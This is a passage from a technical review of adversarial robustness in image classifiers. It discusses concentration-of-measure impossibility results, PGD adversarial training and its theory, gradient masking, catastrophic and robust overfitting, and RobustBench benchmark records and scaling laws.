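Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, extended the argument to any space with enough concentration, but they also assumed that the classifier already makes some errors. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, dropped this assumption, so their theorems apply even to perfect classifiers.

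They consider a class to which the classifier assigns at most half of the space. The rest of the space is then at least half, and by the isoperimetric inequality nearly every point lies close to it. On a sphere, the share of the class that is misclassified or lies within ε of a different label is at least

1 − V × √(π/8) × e^(−(n−1)ε²/2),

where V is the highest density of the class compared with a uniform spread over the sphere.

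Suppose that one class fills the northern half of a sphere in 500 dimensions and another fills the southern half. V is 2 for each class, and for ε = 0.1 the formula gives about 90%. Even with a perfect classifier, then, at least about 90% of northern points are within 0.1 of a point labeled southern. But a northern point that an attacker moves across the equator becomes a southern point, so its new label is correct. This classifier therefore has no adversarial examples if the definition requires that the change leave a point's correct label the same.

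Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, distinguish definitions of adversarial examples that require an error from those that require only a changed prediction. For an accurate classifier, the two kinds of definition nearly coincide if small changes almost never alter the correct label. This assumption is reasonable for photographs of cats and dogs, but it fails for the two half-spheres.

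Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, also count changed predictions. They assume that a smooth function, called a generator, produces every image from a list of d independent, normally distributed numbers. If this function has a Lipschitz constant of L and no class takes up more than half of the images, the share of images whose label changes within a distance η is at least

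1 − √(π/2) × e^(−η²/(2L²)).

At η = 2L this is 83% for any classifier. A typical image has length about √d in the paper's units, so a change of 2L is relatively small when d is large and L isn't.

People are classifiers too, so under these assumptions small changes would also fool human vision. Fawzi and colleagues point out that if people are robust, no very smooth generator with a large d can describe natural images. The theorem's premise would then be false for natural images, and the theorem would not show that networks must be vulnerable on them.

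Their measurements also don't rule out better defences. For CIFAR-10, they used a trained generator with d = 100 and calculated that a change of 10% of an image's length is enough to fool any classifier on a quarter of images. A change of only 0.2% fooled an adversarially trained network, and about 0.02% fooled ordinary networks. Adversarial training therefore increased robustness roughly tenfold, and the bound would allow another fiftyfold increase.

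### How spread out a class has to be

All these results need data that spread over a large part of the space. Shafahi and colleagues' theorem for images shows how demanding this is. If the values of an image run from 0 to 1, the images fill an n-dimensional cube. For changes of ℓ2 length ε, the share of a class that is misclassified or vulnerable is at least

1 − U × e^(−πε²) / (2πε),

where U is the highest density of the class compared with a uniform spread over the cube. (The paper prints 2π in the exponent, but its own lemma gives π, as in Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues' version.)

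For a class of pure random noise, U is 1, and the formula gives more than 99.999% at an ℓ2 length of 1.74, the most that the usual CIFAR-10 limit allows. The guarantee disappears once U exceeds about 150,000. If the images in a class avoided only the brightest 1% of the range for each value, the class would occupy 0.99^3072 of the cube, and U would be at least 2.6 × 10^13. The theorem would then give no guarantee until ε reached about 3. If each value used only half its range, ε would have to be about 26, which is almost half the diagonal of the cube.

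The bound is even weaker for the ℓ∞ norm. At the usual limit of 8/255, it guarantees nothing, even for random noise. Shafahi and colleagues point out that some sets in the cube do expand that slowly under ℓ∞ changes, so the weakness isn't a flaw in the proof.

They also found that the number of pixels doesn't by itself determine how robust a classifier can be. They enlarged MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a square block of identical pixels. Doubling the width and height doubles the ℓ2 length of every image, and they proved that it also exactly doubles the perturbation needed to fool the best possible classifier. Adversarially trained networks followed this prediction, but ordinary networks became far easier to fool on the larger digits, so their extra fragility came from their training.

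Enlarged digits with 3,136 pixels were also much easier to defend than CIFAR-10 images with 3,072 values. Shafahi and colleagues attribute this to the greater variety of the CIFAR-10 images, which makes U smaller. They call the question of whether adversarial examples are inevitable "ill-posed", because the answer depends on the data, the strength of the attacker and the norm.

### Concentrated data permit robust classifiers

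Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, turned the density assumption into a test of whether a robust classifier can exist. They proved that if some classifier has a robust error of at most δ against ℓ2 changes of size ε, then at least one class has at least 1 − δ of its probability inside a set whose volume is at most a constant times e^(−nε).

The proof removes a layer of thickness ε from the region that the classifier assigns to the class, because a point is safe only if it lies at least ε inside the region. In high dimensions, nearly all the volume is close to the surface. If the region is a ball of radius 1 in 3,072 dimensions, removing a layer 0.01 thick leaves 0.99^3072, or about 4 × 10^−14, of the volume. For the classifier to be robust, almost all of the class has to fit into what is left.

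Concentration is necessary for a robust classifier to exist, but it is not sufficient, because two classes could be concentrated in the same place. Pal and colleagues therefore add a condition on separation. Suppose all but a share δ of each class lies in that class's own set, and at most a share γ of the class lies within 2ε of the other classes' sets. Then some classifier has a robust error of at most δ + γ. It assigns each set's label to every point within ε of that set, with adjustments where the enlarged sets overlap.

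One of their examples uses a high-dimensional sphere, where the earlier theorems had seemed strongest. The first class lies in a small cap, within 0.1 of a fixed point, and its density rises without limit towards that point. The second class covers the rest of the sphere evenly. The unbounded density makes Shafahi and colleagues' bound vacuous. Points in the first class are equally likely to be at any distance up to 0.1 from the fixed point, so a change of 0.01 can move only a tenth of them out of the cap. Almost all of the second class is far away, near the equator. A classifier that separates the cap from the rest of the sphere with a plane therefore has a robust error of only about 5% when the classes are equally common.

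Pal and colleagues explain that this doesn't contradict the earlier proofs, because those proofs require data that are sufficiently spread out. It also doesn't provide a general method for training a robust classifier. Certified defences are further evidence that image data don't meet the conditions for inevitable failure at the perturbation sizes those defences cover.

Direct measurements support this. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) estimated the concentration of measure in image datasets from samples and concluded that it isn't the only reason existing classifiers are vulnerable. Concentration of measure, in which every large set is close to nearly every point, makes robustness harder. Pal and colleagues use "concentration" differently, to mean that each class occupies a tiny volume, which makes robustness possible.

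Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues shrank high-resolution images to a series of smaller sizes, which varied the number of pixels while keeping the content the same. The volume occupied by each class decreased exponentially as the number of pixels grew. The conditions for the impossibility theorems are therefore further from being met at high resolution, which by itself might suggest that large images are easier to defend.

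Attacks nevertheless became easier as resolution rose. The distortion needed for a given success rate fell steadily, both for standard networks and for networks designed to be more robust. Forcing a network to give one particular wrong label took only slightly more distortion than causing any error, and this gap also narrowed. The result for robust networks differs from Shafahi and colleagues' finding on enlarged digits, perhaps because repeating pixels adds no detail, whereas real high-resolution photographs contain more. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause is the data or the design of the networks.

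Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, attribute adversarial examples to the networks themselves. They examined the set of all inputs that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, this set varies along about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions. By the same measure, the real photographs in a class vary along about 10. A set that extends in nearly every direction passes close to almost any image, including images of other classes. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional sets had higher robust accuracy, but even the most robust networks had sets with far more dimensions than the photographs.

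The measurement may partly reflect the vulnerability it is meant to explain. Salvatore and colleagues sampled each set by starting from random noise and adjusting it until the network became confident. If a small adjustment is enough, the samples keep most of their initial noise, which varies in every direction. The high dimension would then reflect how easily the network can be fooled from any starting point. The correlation between dimension and robust accuracy doesn't show which causes which.

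## Training on fresh adversarial examples at every step

The impossibility theorems do not rule out a robust image classifier at the perturbation sizes researchers usually test, so the remaining problem is to train one. The main response to the failure of training on stored sets of adversarial examples came from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). They first specified what a robust network would have to achieve, then derived the training procedure from that.

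### The min-max objective

Their objective is

min over θ of the average, over images x with labels y, of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

Here θ stands for the network's weights, L is the loss, and S is the set of changes the attacker may make, such as all changes of at most 8 out of 255 per colour value. The attacker solves the inner maximum by finding the change that most increases the loss on one image. The defender solves the outer minimum by finding weights that keep the loss small even after that change.

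If the average worst-case loss is low, no attack method can fool the network on many images. A network that misclassifies an image gives the correct label a probability of at most one half, so its loss on that image is at least 0.69. If the average worst-case loss were 0.01, an attacker could therefore fool the network on at most 1.4% of images. Training on a stored set of adversarial examples measures the loss on only a few fixed changes to each image. That loss can never exceed the worst-case loss, and it may fall far below it once training has changed the weights.

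### One training step

For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues process each photograph in a batch as follows:

1. Pick a random starting point in the ε-ball by adding a random amount between −8 and 8 to every colour value.
2. With the weights held fixed, compute how the loss changes with each value, and move each value by 2 in the direction that raises the loss. Clip any value that is now more than 8 away from the original. Do this seven times.
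3. With the altered image held fixed, compute how its loss changes with the weights, and update the weights to lower it.

The repeated move in step 2 is projected gradient descent, or PGD:

x ← clip(x + α × sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))),

where α is the step size and ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. (The name says "descent" because raising the loss is the same as descending on its negative.) Suppose a value is 100 in the photograph and the random start puts it at 97. If the loss keeps rising with this value, it goes to 99, 101, 103, 105 and 107, and then stays at the limit of 108. But the direction can also reverse on the way, because the slope for one value depends on all the others. The fast gradient sign method misses this, since it measures the slope once, at the photograph, and then moves the full distance.

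The extra accuracy takes more training time, because each image needs seven gradient calculations for the attack and one for the weights, while ordinary training needs only the one for the weights.

A run of 200 epochs over CIFAR-10's 50,000 training photographs produces 10 million adversarial examples, or 200 for each photograph. That is still a finite number, and far too few to cover the ε-balls around the photographs, so coverage cannot explain why adversarial training works.

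It matters that each example attacked the network that was about to learn from it. If someone saved all 10 million and used them to train a new network from scratch, many would exploit faults of a half-trained network that no longer exists, and none would be guaranteed to come close to the worst case for the new network.

### How well it worked

The table gives Mądry and colleagues' results for a large CIFAR-10 network under changes of up to 8 out of 255.

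| Training | Clean accuracy | Fast gradient sign attack | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
| Fast gradient sign examples | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PGD examples | 87.3% | 56.1% | 50.0% | 45.8% |

Each adversarially trained network was trained on fresh examples at every step, but only the one trained on PGD examples became robust. Fresh examples are therefore not enough, and the attack used in training also has to produce examples whose loss is close to the inner maximum.

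PGD can get stuck on a local peak of the loss, so Mądry and colleagues tested whether it misses much higher ones. They restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of a few images. The peaks it reached were far apart, but their losses were nearly equal, with no outliers. The researchers conjecture that no attack relying only on gradients will do much better, though they accept that isolated higher peaks may exist. Longer attacks with more starts did find some further errors. On MNIST, with changes of up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, accuracy was 93.2% after 40 steps from one start and 89.3% after 100 steps from each of 20 starts.

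Network size also mattered. Very small networks trained on PGD examples gave every image the same label, although the same networks were accurate after ordinary training.

The MNIST network had evidently learned something more general than a list of attacks. Its first layer used only 3 of its 32 filters, and each of those set every pixel below some threshold to zero, so no permitted change to a sufficiently dark pixel affected the filter's output. This resembles the rounding step that made Schmidt and colleagues' black-and-white data easy to defend, except that here the network learned it during training. The filters were not enough on their own, because when Mądry and colleagues built such features into a network by hand, without adversarial training, PGD fooled it on every test image.

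### Why the attack can stay fixed during the weight update

The update in step 3 treats the altered image as a constant. Yet the worst change depends on the weights, so changing the weights may move it. Danskin's theorem, a result from the 1960s, explains when one can ignore this. Let φ(θ) be the highest loss in the ball. If the loss varies smoothly with the weights and exactly one change δ* attains the maximum, then

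∇φ(θ) = ∇_θ L(θ, x + δ*, y).

The gradient of the worst-case loss is thus the ordinary gradient at the worst example. Suppose a classifier's score is its input times a single weight w, and positive scores are correct. If w = 2, the input is 1 and the attacker can change the input by at most 0.1, the attacker lowers it to 0.9, for a score of 1.8. If training raises w to 2.1, the attacker's best move is still to subtract 0.1, so the worst score rises by 0.9 × 0.1, the same as if the input had been held fixed at 0.9.

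Real networks break the theorem's conditions in several ways. For example, ReLU units make the loss change slope abruptly at some weights, but Mądry and colleagues argue that training will practically never land exactly on such a point.

A more serious problem is that PGD may return a local peak instead of the true maximum. One answer is to apply the theorem to a smaller region in which that peak is the highest point. The update then lowers the loss there, but may not lower it at a worse example elsewhere in the ball. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) shows that a wrong solution to the inner problem can produce a gradient of zero, which stops training. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) states that the theorem "does not strictly apply" and justifies the method by its good results in practice.

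When several adversarial examples tie for the highest loss, a training step based on one of them can fail to lower the worst-case loss, even if the attack is perfect. Mądry and colleagues stated, as a corollary, that moving against the gradient at any worst-case example lowers the worst-case loss. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues disproved this with a counterexample in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (2023). The original proof shows that moving along the gradient raises the worst-case loss, but it doesn't follow that moving the opposite way lowers it.

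The counterexample in Cevher's talk *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game* has a single weight. With two weights, a training step against one worst-case attack can increase the worst-case loss. Let the loss be 2δa + b, where a and b are weights and the attacker picks δ between −1 and 1. The worst-case loss is 2|a| + b. At a = 0 and b = 1 it equals 1, and every δ is equally bad. If the attack returns δ = 1, the gradient is 2 for a and 1 for b. A gradient descent step of size 0.1 gives a = −0.2 and b = 0.9, which raises the worst-case loss to 1.3 because the attacker can switch to δ = −1. Averaging the gradients for δ = 1 and δ = −1 cancels the part for a, so a step of the same size changes only b and lowers the worst-case loss to 0.9.

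Latorre and colleagues' remedy generalises this averaging. It computes several adversarial examples for an image and looks for the best weighted combination of their gradients, as *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) explains.

Near-ties seem common. Cevher reports that PGD runs from different starting points end at clearly different perturbations, which fits the scattered peaks of similar height that Mądry and colleagues found. In an experiment on CIFAR-10, the new method gained robustness faster than PGD training early on and was more stable. But PGD training still did better on networks with ReLU units and batch normalisation (a standard way of rescaling a network's internal values), so closing the gap in the proof hasn't so far produced more robust networks of the usual kind. Latorre and colleagues write that current theory can't explain why PGD training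 does better on these networks.

### What happens when the training attack is weak

Any practical attack gives only a lower bound on the inner maximum, which is the highest loss that any allowed perturbation can cause. Training lowers the loss that the attack finds, and it can do this either by making the network robust or by making the attack fail to find damaging perturbations that still exist. Researchers have often found that adversarial training had made the attack fail in this way.

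Szegedy and colleagues refreshed their pool of adversarial examples a part at a time, so it always included some aimed at earlier weights. Goodfellow and colleagues used the fast gradient sign method to generate examples against the current weights at every step, but this one-step attack was cruder. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* applied one-step adversarial training to ImageNet. Against one-step attacks of size 8, accuracy rose from 27.2% to 74.5%, close to the 77.6% on clean images. Against an iterative attack of the same size, it rose only from 1.8% to 3.0%.

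That study also found an effect called label leaking. A network trained on fast gradient sign examples classified 76.6% of clean images correctly, but 88.7% of images altered by the same attack. The attack computes its direction from the true label, so the pattern it adds carries information about that label, and the network had learned to use it. The second network in Mądry and colleagues' table showed the same effect, scoring 95.1% under attack and 90.3% without. On MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues' original network leaked only 79 labels among 10,000 test images, too few for anyone to have noticed in 2014.

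The ImageNet researchers avoided the leak by aiming each one-step attack at the label with the lowest predicted probability, which can be chosen without knowing the true label. They also drew ε at random for each image, because networks trained at one fixed size became robust only to that size. The leak also disappears with iterative attacks, presumably because their patterns are less predictable. But training on iterative examples gave them no benefit on ImageNet, and they suspected that a benefit would require much larger networks.

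Removing the leak didn't fix the underlying weakness. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) examined the same ImageNet network and found that training had made its gradients misleading, an effect known as gradient masking. Suppose that brightening a pixel by 8 would cause an error, but that the loss dips slightly for the first unit of brightening. A one-step attack uses only the slope at the original photograph, where darkening raises the loss, so it darkens the pixel by 8 and misses the error. The training loss is then low, although brightening the pixel would still cause the error.

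Their measurements fit this explanation. On an ordinary network, a one-step attack reached on average 19% of the loss that an iterative attack reached, compared with 7% on the adversarially trained network. The gradients were larger after adversarial training (0.17 compared with 0.10), but they pointed in directions less useful to an attacker. One-step examples computed on a different, undefended network caused the trained network to misclassify 36.3% of images, more than the 26.6% for examples computed on the trained network itself.

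Tramèr and colleagues compare this to reward hacking, in which a system scores well on its formal objective in a way its designers didn't intend. They show that both masking and true robustness are global minima of the one-step objective, so better optimisation alone would not rule out masking.

For testing, they proposed taking a small random step before calculating the gradient, which moves the attack out of the distorted region around the photograph. For training, they proposed ensemble adversarial training, which adds examples computed on other networks whose weights stay fixed. The network being trained can't weaken those examples, because they don't depend on its weights. This method returns to something close to a stored set, mixed with fresh examples. It worked well against attackers who couldn't see the weights, and one of the resulting networks won the first round of a 2017 defence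 competition. Mądry and colleagues point out that PGD still reliably fools such networks when the attacker knows the weights. The usual remedy for masking is now a multi-step attack with a random start, used in both training and testing.

Because multi-step attacks are slow, researchers returned to one-step training. *Fast is better than free* (2020) made it work by starting each one-step attack from a random point in the ball. The paper also named the characteristic failure of one-step training, catastrophic overfitting. When it occurs, robust accuracy under PGD suddenly drops to 0%, even on the training images, while accuracy under the one-step attack rises sharply, so the training loss doesn't reveal the failure. A simple safeguard is to run PGD on a small batch at regular intervals and stop training when accuracy collapses.

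The random start helps less than it first seemed to. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) found that at a limit of 16 out of 255, one-step training with a random start reached 22.24% accuracy under a strong PGD attack, compared with 30.65% for ten-step training. The paper attributes the random start's benefit to shorter perturbations on average. With a limit and step of 8, for example, a value that starts at −5 ends at only 3. The slope is more accurate over short distances, so the attack fails less often, but this advantage disappears as the limit grows.

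*Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) attributed the benefit of fast adversarial training to the network's ability to recover from collapse rather than to a random start. Training with a random start still collapsed after about 15,000 batches. A network trained without one, but given a few batches of PGD training whenever a collapse began, collapsed several times and recovered each time.

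*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that, before the collapse, a few of the supposedly adversarial examples begin to lower the loss instead of raising it, which is what the misleading slope in the pixel example would produce. Adding a penalty that discourages such examples prevented the collapse with almost no extra computation. *SORA* (2026) lists the other types of remedy now in use: more random noise, step sizes that adapt during training, and starting points taken from perturbations computed earlier in the run.

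Researchers still disagree about the cause. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) found that a collapsed network has lost nearly all the features it had used for several classes. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) likens the training perturbation to the trigger of a backdoor, a planted pattern that makes a network give a particular answer. The proposed mechanism resembles label leaking. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (November 2026) proposes an explanation based on how the weights move.

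Even PGD may be maximising the wrong quantity, because the change with the highest loss doesn't always cause an error. Suppose one change to an input gives the correct label a probability of 34% and two wrong labels 33% each. The network's answer is still right, and the loss is 1.08. Another change gives the correct label 45% and a wrong one 55%. The answer is now wrong, but the loss is only 0.80. An attack that maximises the loss would select the first change and miss the error.

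Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, therefore give the attacker a separate goal. They run one attack for each wrong label, maximising that label's lead over the correct one, and keep the most successful result. The classifier still trains on the usual loss. In the CIFAR-10 learning curves that Cevher shows, this removed robust overfitting, a gradual decline in robust accuracy on test images late in training. The method needs nine attacks per image on CIFAR-10 and far more on ImageNet.

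### Training as a game that may never settle

Adversarial training resembles a game in which the attacker's gain is the classifier's loss. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices where neither player can do better by changing only their own. In *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2022) proved that players who take turns giving their best response may never reach an equilibrium, even when a robust one exists.

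Their proof concerns linear classifiers, and a single input value is enough to illustrate it. Suppose the value averages 0.01 for images in the positive class and −0.01 for those in the negative class, and the attacker may shift it by up to 0.02. A classifier trained on clean data gives this value a positive weight. The attacker then lowers it by 0.02 in the positive class and raises it by 0.02 in the negative class, so the averages become −0.01 and 0.01. A classifier trained on the altered data therefore gives the value a negative weight. The attacker responds by shifting the original values in the opposite direction, so the averages become 0.03 and −0.03. The next classifier returns to a positive weight, and the cycle repeats.

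At the equilibrium, the attacker shifts the value by only 0.01. Both classes then average zero, so the value doesn't help tell them apart and the best classifier gives it no weight. At that point, the attacker gains nothing by shifting the value further. Balcan and colleagues proved that every equilibrium of their game leads to this classifier, which ignores all the values an attacker could reverse. The attack that produces this classifier is weaker than the limit allows, so an attacker who always does the most immediate damage never uses it.

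They tested this on artificial data with 2,000 such weak values and one strong value that indicates the right class 70% of the time. Together the weak values identify the class almost perfectly, because their signals add up to 20 while the noise in the sum is only about 0.45, but an attacker can reverse them all. Alternating training produced a classifier with 100% accuracy on clean data and 0% under attack. Training on the exact formula for the worst case, which recomputes the attack as the weights change, gave 70% accuracy both on clean data and under attack.

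This explains much about repeated retraining but less about Mądry and colleagues' method, although Balcan and colleagues present their game as a model of it. In the game, the classifier trains to completion against one fixed attack before the attacker moves, whereas Mądry and colleagues update the weights once and then compute a new attack. In the example, training on the altered data pushes a positive weight down and a negative weight up. A small update therefore moves the weight towards zero, where it should be, while training to completion carries it past zero.

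Balcan and colleagues' results on MNIST support this distinction. They trained a linear classifier to tell zeros from ones and varied the number of weight updates per attack. With one update, alternating training produced a classifier about as robust as training on the exact formula did. A second update lowered robust accuracy by about 10 percentage points, and a third brought the total drop to almost 20. With five updates, robust accuracy was about 20% after ten rounds, compared with about 80% for training on the exact formula.

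In the 2017 retraining experiment, the researchers trained the network for five epochs on ten fixed perturbation directions before computing new ones, rather than computing new ones at every step. If each new pool replaced the old one, the network could have cycled as the linear classifier does, which would be consistent with the fooling rate no longer falling after the first round. Cycling fits the Go experiments less well, because KataGo kept its old training games and could still beat earlier attackers.

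Keeping old examples can stop the cycle. Suppose a stored set for the single weak value contains three examples shifted against the correct class for every one shifted towards it. The average in the positive class is three quarters of −0.01 plus one quarter of 0.03, which is zero, so the best linear classifier ignores the value. Two kinds of stored perturbation, in the right proportions, are enough here. Fictitious play, which trained on all past universal perturbations, relies on the same kind of averaging.

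Deep networks don't satisfy the assumptions of Balcan and colleagues' proof, which requires input values to be independent within each class and each player to always find its exact best response. General convergence proofs usually require a convex–concave game, in which the loss is bowl-shaped in the classifier's choices and dome-shaped in the attacker's, and even the linear game doesn't meet this condition.

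*Solving Neural Min-Max Games* (2025) extends such proofs to some games between neural networks. It proves that the players converge if the loss is convex–concave in the networks' outputs and the architectures, starting weights and training dynamics are suitable. The loss can still be highly irregular as a function of the weights. The paper also proves convergence for attacks that optimise the inputs of fixed, very wide networks with random weights. These guarantees don't yet extend to the adversarial training procedure that Mądry and colleagues introduced, because the image classifier's weights are neither random nor fixed and the attacker chooses a separate change for every image.

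## What benchmarks show when the number of examples grows

The practical reading is a claim about scale. The largest experiments relevant to it use adversarial training, which generates fresh examples during training, rather than retraining on a stored set. Fresh examples should help a network more than the same number of stored ones, so if hundreds of millions of fresh examples fall short of a target, an equally large stored set probably would too.

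### How RobustBench scores a network

Robustness figures from different papers are hard to compare, because many defences look strong only under the attacks their inventors chose. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) introduced a public leaderboard that tests every network in the same way. An exact score would count the test images for which no permitted change causes an error. No known method can compute this efficiently in general, because the problem is NP-hard even for single-layer networks. RobustBench therefore counts the images that the network still classifies correctly under a set of strong attacks, which gives an upper bound on the exact score.

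The standard test is AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein (2020) introduced in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*. It runs four attacks in turn, each only on the images that the earlier ones failed to change enough:

1. a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size and raises the usual loss;
2. the same attack with a loss that stays the same when all the network's scores are multiplied by a constant, so that a network can't weaken the attack just by producing very large scores;
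3. FAB, which looks for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label;
4. Square Attack, which uses only the network's outputs and no gradients.

An image counts towards robust accuracy only if all four attacks fail on it. Combining them helps because attacks with similar success rates often fool a network on different images. The attacks use the same settings for every network, so nobody can choose settings that weaken them.

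Ecosyste.ms' *robustbench*, a copy of the benchmark's software guide, gives a small example with 50 test images and only the two PGD-type attacks. The network classified 46 images correctly before the attacks. The first attack fooled it on 19 of these and the second on one of the remaining 27, which left an accuracy of 52%. A plain PGD attack had left an accuracy of 58%.

AutoAttack is unreliable for some kinds of defence, so RobustBench doesn't accept networks whose gradients are generally zero, whose answers involve randomness, or which run an optimisation procedure on each input. For example, the 2024 paper *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* estimates that randomised combinations of networks come close to the best known accuracy under AutoAttack, although adaptive attacks reduce their accuracy to almost zero.

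RobustBench also lists the lowest accuracy that any attack has achieved against each network it accepts. This matters near the top of the ranking. MeanSparse, which adds an operation to a trained network, seemed to raise the best CIFAR-10 network's accuracy under AutoAttack from 73.71% to 75.28%. RobustBench reports that accuracy fell to 73.10% under an attack that approximated the gradient of the added operation, so the apparent improvement disappeared. Another defence fell from 71.28% to 64.20% under an attack that used examples computed on the network the defence was built from.

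### From 44% to 74% on CIFAR-10

The table shows some of the successive records on RobustBench for changes of up to 8 out of 255. Each accuracy is the lowest that any attack has achieved against that network. WRN stands for WideResNet, the type of network, and the two numbers after it give the depth and width.

| Year | Network | Images added to CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
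| 2017 | WRN-34-10 (Mądry and colleagues) | None | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| 2020 | WRN-70-16 | None | 85.3% | 57.1% |
| 2020 | WRN-70-16 | Extra photographs | 91.1% | 65.9% |
| 2021 | WRN-70-16 | 100 million generated | 88.7% | 66.1% |
| 2023 | WRN-70-16 | 50 million generated | 93.3% | 70.7% |
| 2024 | WRN-82-8 | 300 million generated | 93.1% | 71.6% |
| 2024 | WRN-94-16 | 300 million generated | 93.7% | 73.7% |

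The two networks from 2020 give the clearest measure of what extra photographs contribute, because they have the same architecture and come from the same paper. The one trained with more photographs is almost nine percentage points more robust. The 2021 network shows that generated images can replace the photographs. The 2023 network used half as many generated images, but from a better generator, and the network's robust accuracy was 4.6 points higher. Other details of training also changed between these papers, so not all of the improvement is due to the images.

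Network size contributes less. Among networks that the same researchers trained with 100 million generated images, a small ResNet reached 58.5% robust accuracy, a WRN-28-10 63.4% and a WRN-70-16 66.1%. Size seems to matter even less without added images. In one pair of networks trained on CIFAR-10 alone, a WRN-70-16 scored only 1.4 points higher than a WRN-34-10.

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues trained the last two networks in the table. Their WRN-82-8 took about as much computation to train as the 2023 network, but it has 79 million weights instead of 267 million, which let them train it on more images. This better balance between network size and number of images gained 0.9 points. They gained another 2.1 points by using more computation for both a larger network and more training.

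The WRN-94-16 is still the top entry on the leaderboard. Bunzel (2026) notes in *VanillaBench* that no network listed there is newer than 2024. Bunzel names MeanSparse as the most robust, but counts only AutoAttack results. Outside the leaderboard, Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) report a higher figure in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, where a large vision transformer reaches 74.97% under AutoAttack.

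Their experiments also help separate the effect of network size from that of training length. A smaller transformer reached 71.3% after 2,000 epochs and 72.5% when trained three times as long. The large one reached 72.2% after 2,000 epochs. The record took both the large network and 10,000 epochs.

On ImageNet, attacks are usually limited to changing each pixel value by only 4 out of 255. The best network in Ecosyste.ms' copy of the results has a robust accuracy of 59.68% and a clean accuracy of 78.62%. Robust accuracy is 29.22% for an adversarially trained ResNet-50 from 2019 and 0% for an ordinary ResNet-50.

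These gains come with lower accuracy on clean images. Bunzel compared robust networks with ordinary ones of the same architecture and found that the robust ones were on average 7.9 points less accurate on clean CIFAR-10 images and 8.5 points less on ImageNet. The figures for the ordinary networks came from published papers and model collections, so differences in training methods may account for some of the gap.

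### Why new images help more than new attacks

Continuing adversarial training for too long on the same images can make a network less robust to attacks on new ones. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) adversarially trained a network on CIFAR-10, with changes to each pixel value limited to 8 out of 255, and tested it with ten-step PGD throughout. They reduced the size of the weight updates after 100 epochs and again after 150. Shortly after the first reduction, the network misclassified 43.2% of test images under attack. By the end of training, this error rate had risen to 51.4%, even though the loss on attacked training images had continued to fall.

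This is robust overfitting. Every epoch produced 50,000 fresh adversarial examples, but they all lay close to the same 50,000 photographs. The network got better at resisting attacks on those photographs and worse at resisting attacks on new ones. Stopping training at the best moment would have preserved about eight percentage points, more than most of the steps in the table.

Wu and colleagues measured how much new images can help by training the smaller transformer for 1,000 epochs in each run and varying only the share of training images that came from a generator. With an epoch counted as the usual 50,000 images, each run used about 50 million adversarial examples. The table shows accuracy on test images under a 40-step PGD attack.

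| Share of generated images | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.2% | 56.9% |
| 10% | 88.9% | 62.6% |
| 20% | 91.3% | 66.7% |
| 50% | 93.3% | 71.3% |
| 90% | 94.4% | 73.8% |
| 100% | 94.4% | 73.6% |

Spreading the same number of adversarial examples over more images raised robust accuracy by 17 points. Wu and colleagues kept the final version of each network instead of stopping early, so robust overfitting probably lowered the result for the network trained only on photographs. Transformers also need a lot of data even without an attacker, as that network's poor clean accuracy suggests.

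The usefulness of 50 million adversarial examples depends heavily on how many different images they were made from. Covering arguments are about the number of points needed to fill the ε-ball around each photograph, but the limited number of photographs seems to be a bigger problem for the networks people actually train.

### A scaling law with a ceiling

Bartoldson and colleagues tried to predict how far more data and larger networks could take adversarial training. They trained WideResNets with between 6 million and 316 million weights on between 5 million and 100 million generated images. The images came from seven generator set-ups of different quality. They then fitted this formula to the networks' loss on test images:

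loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E.

N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants estimated from the experiments. A/N^α shrinks as the network grows, and B/D^β shrinks as the dataset grows, but E remains however large both become. B and E depend on the quality of the generated images, which Bartoldson and colleagues measured by how much the images' statistics differ from those of real ones.

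Because α and β are nearly equal, the formula implies that the best way to use 100 times as much computation is to make the network about 9 times larger and train it on about 11 times as many images. Networks trained according to the formula beat the previous record, which is good evidence that it works at or slightly beyond the sizes used to fit it.

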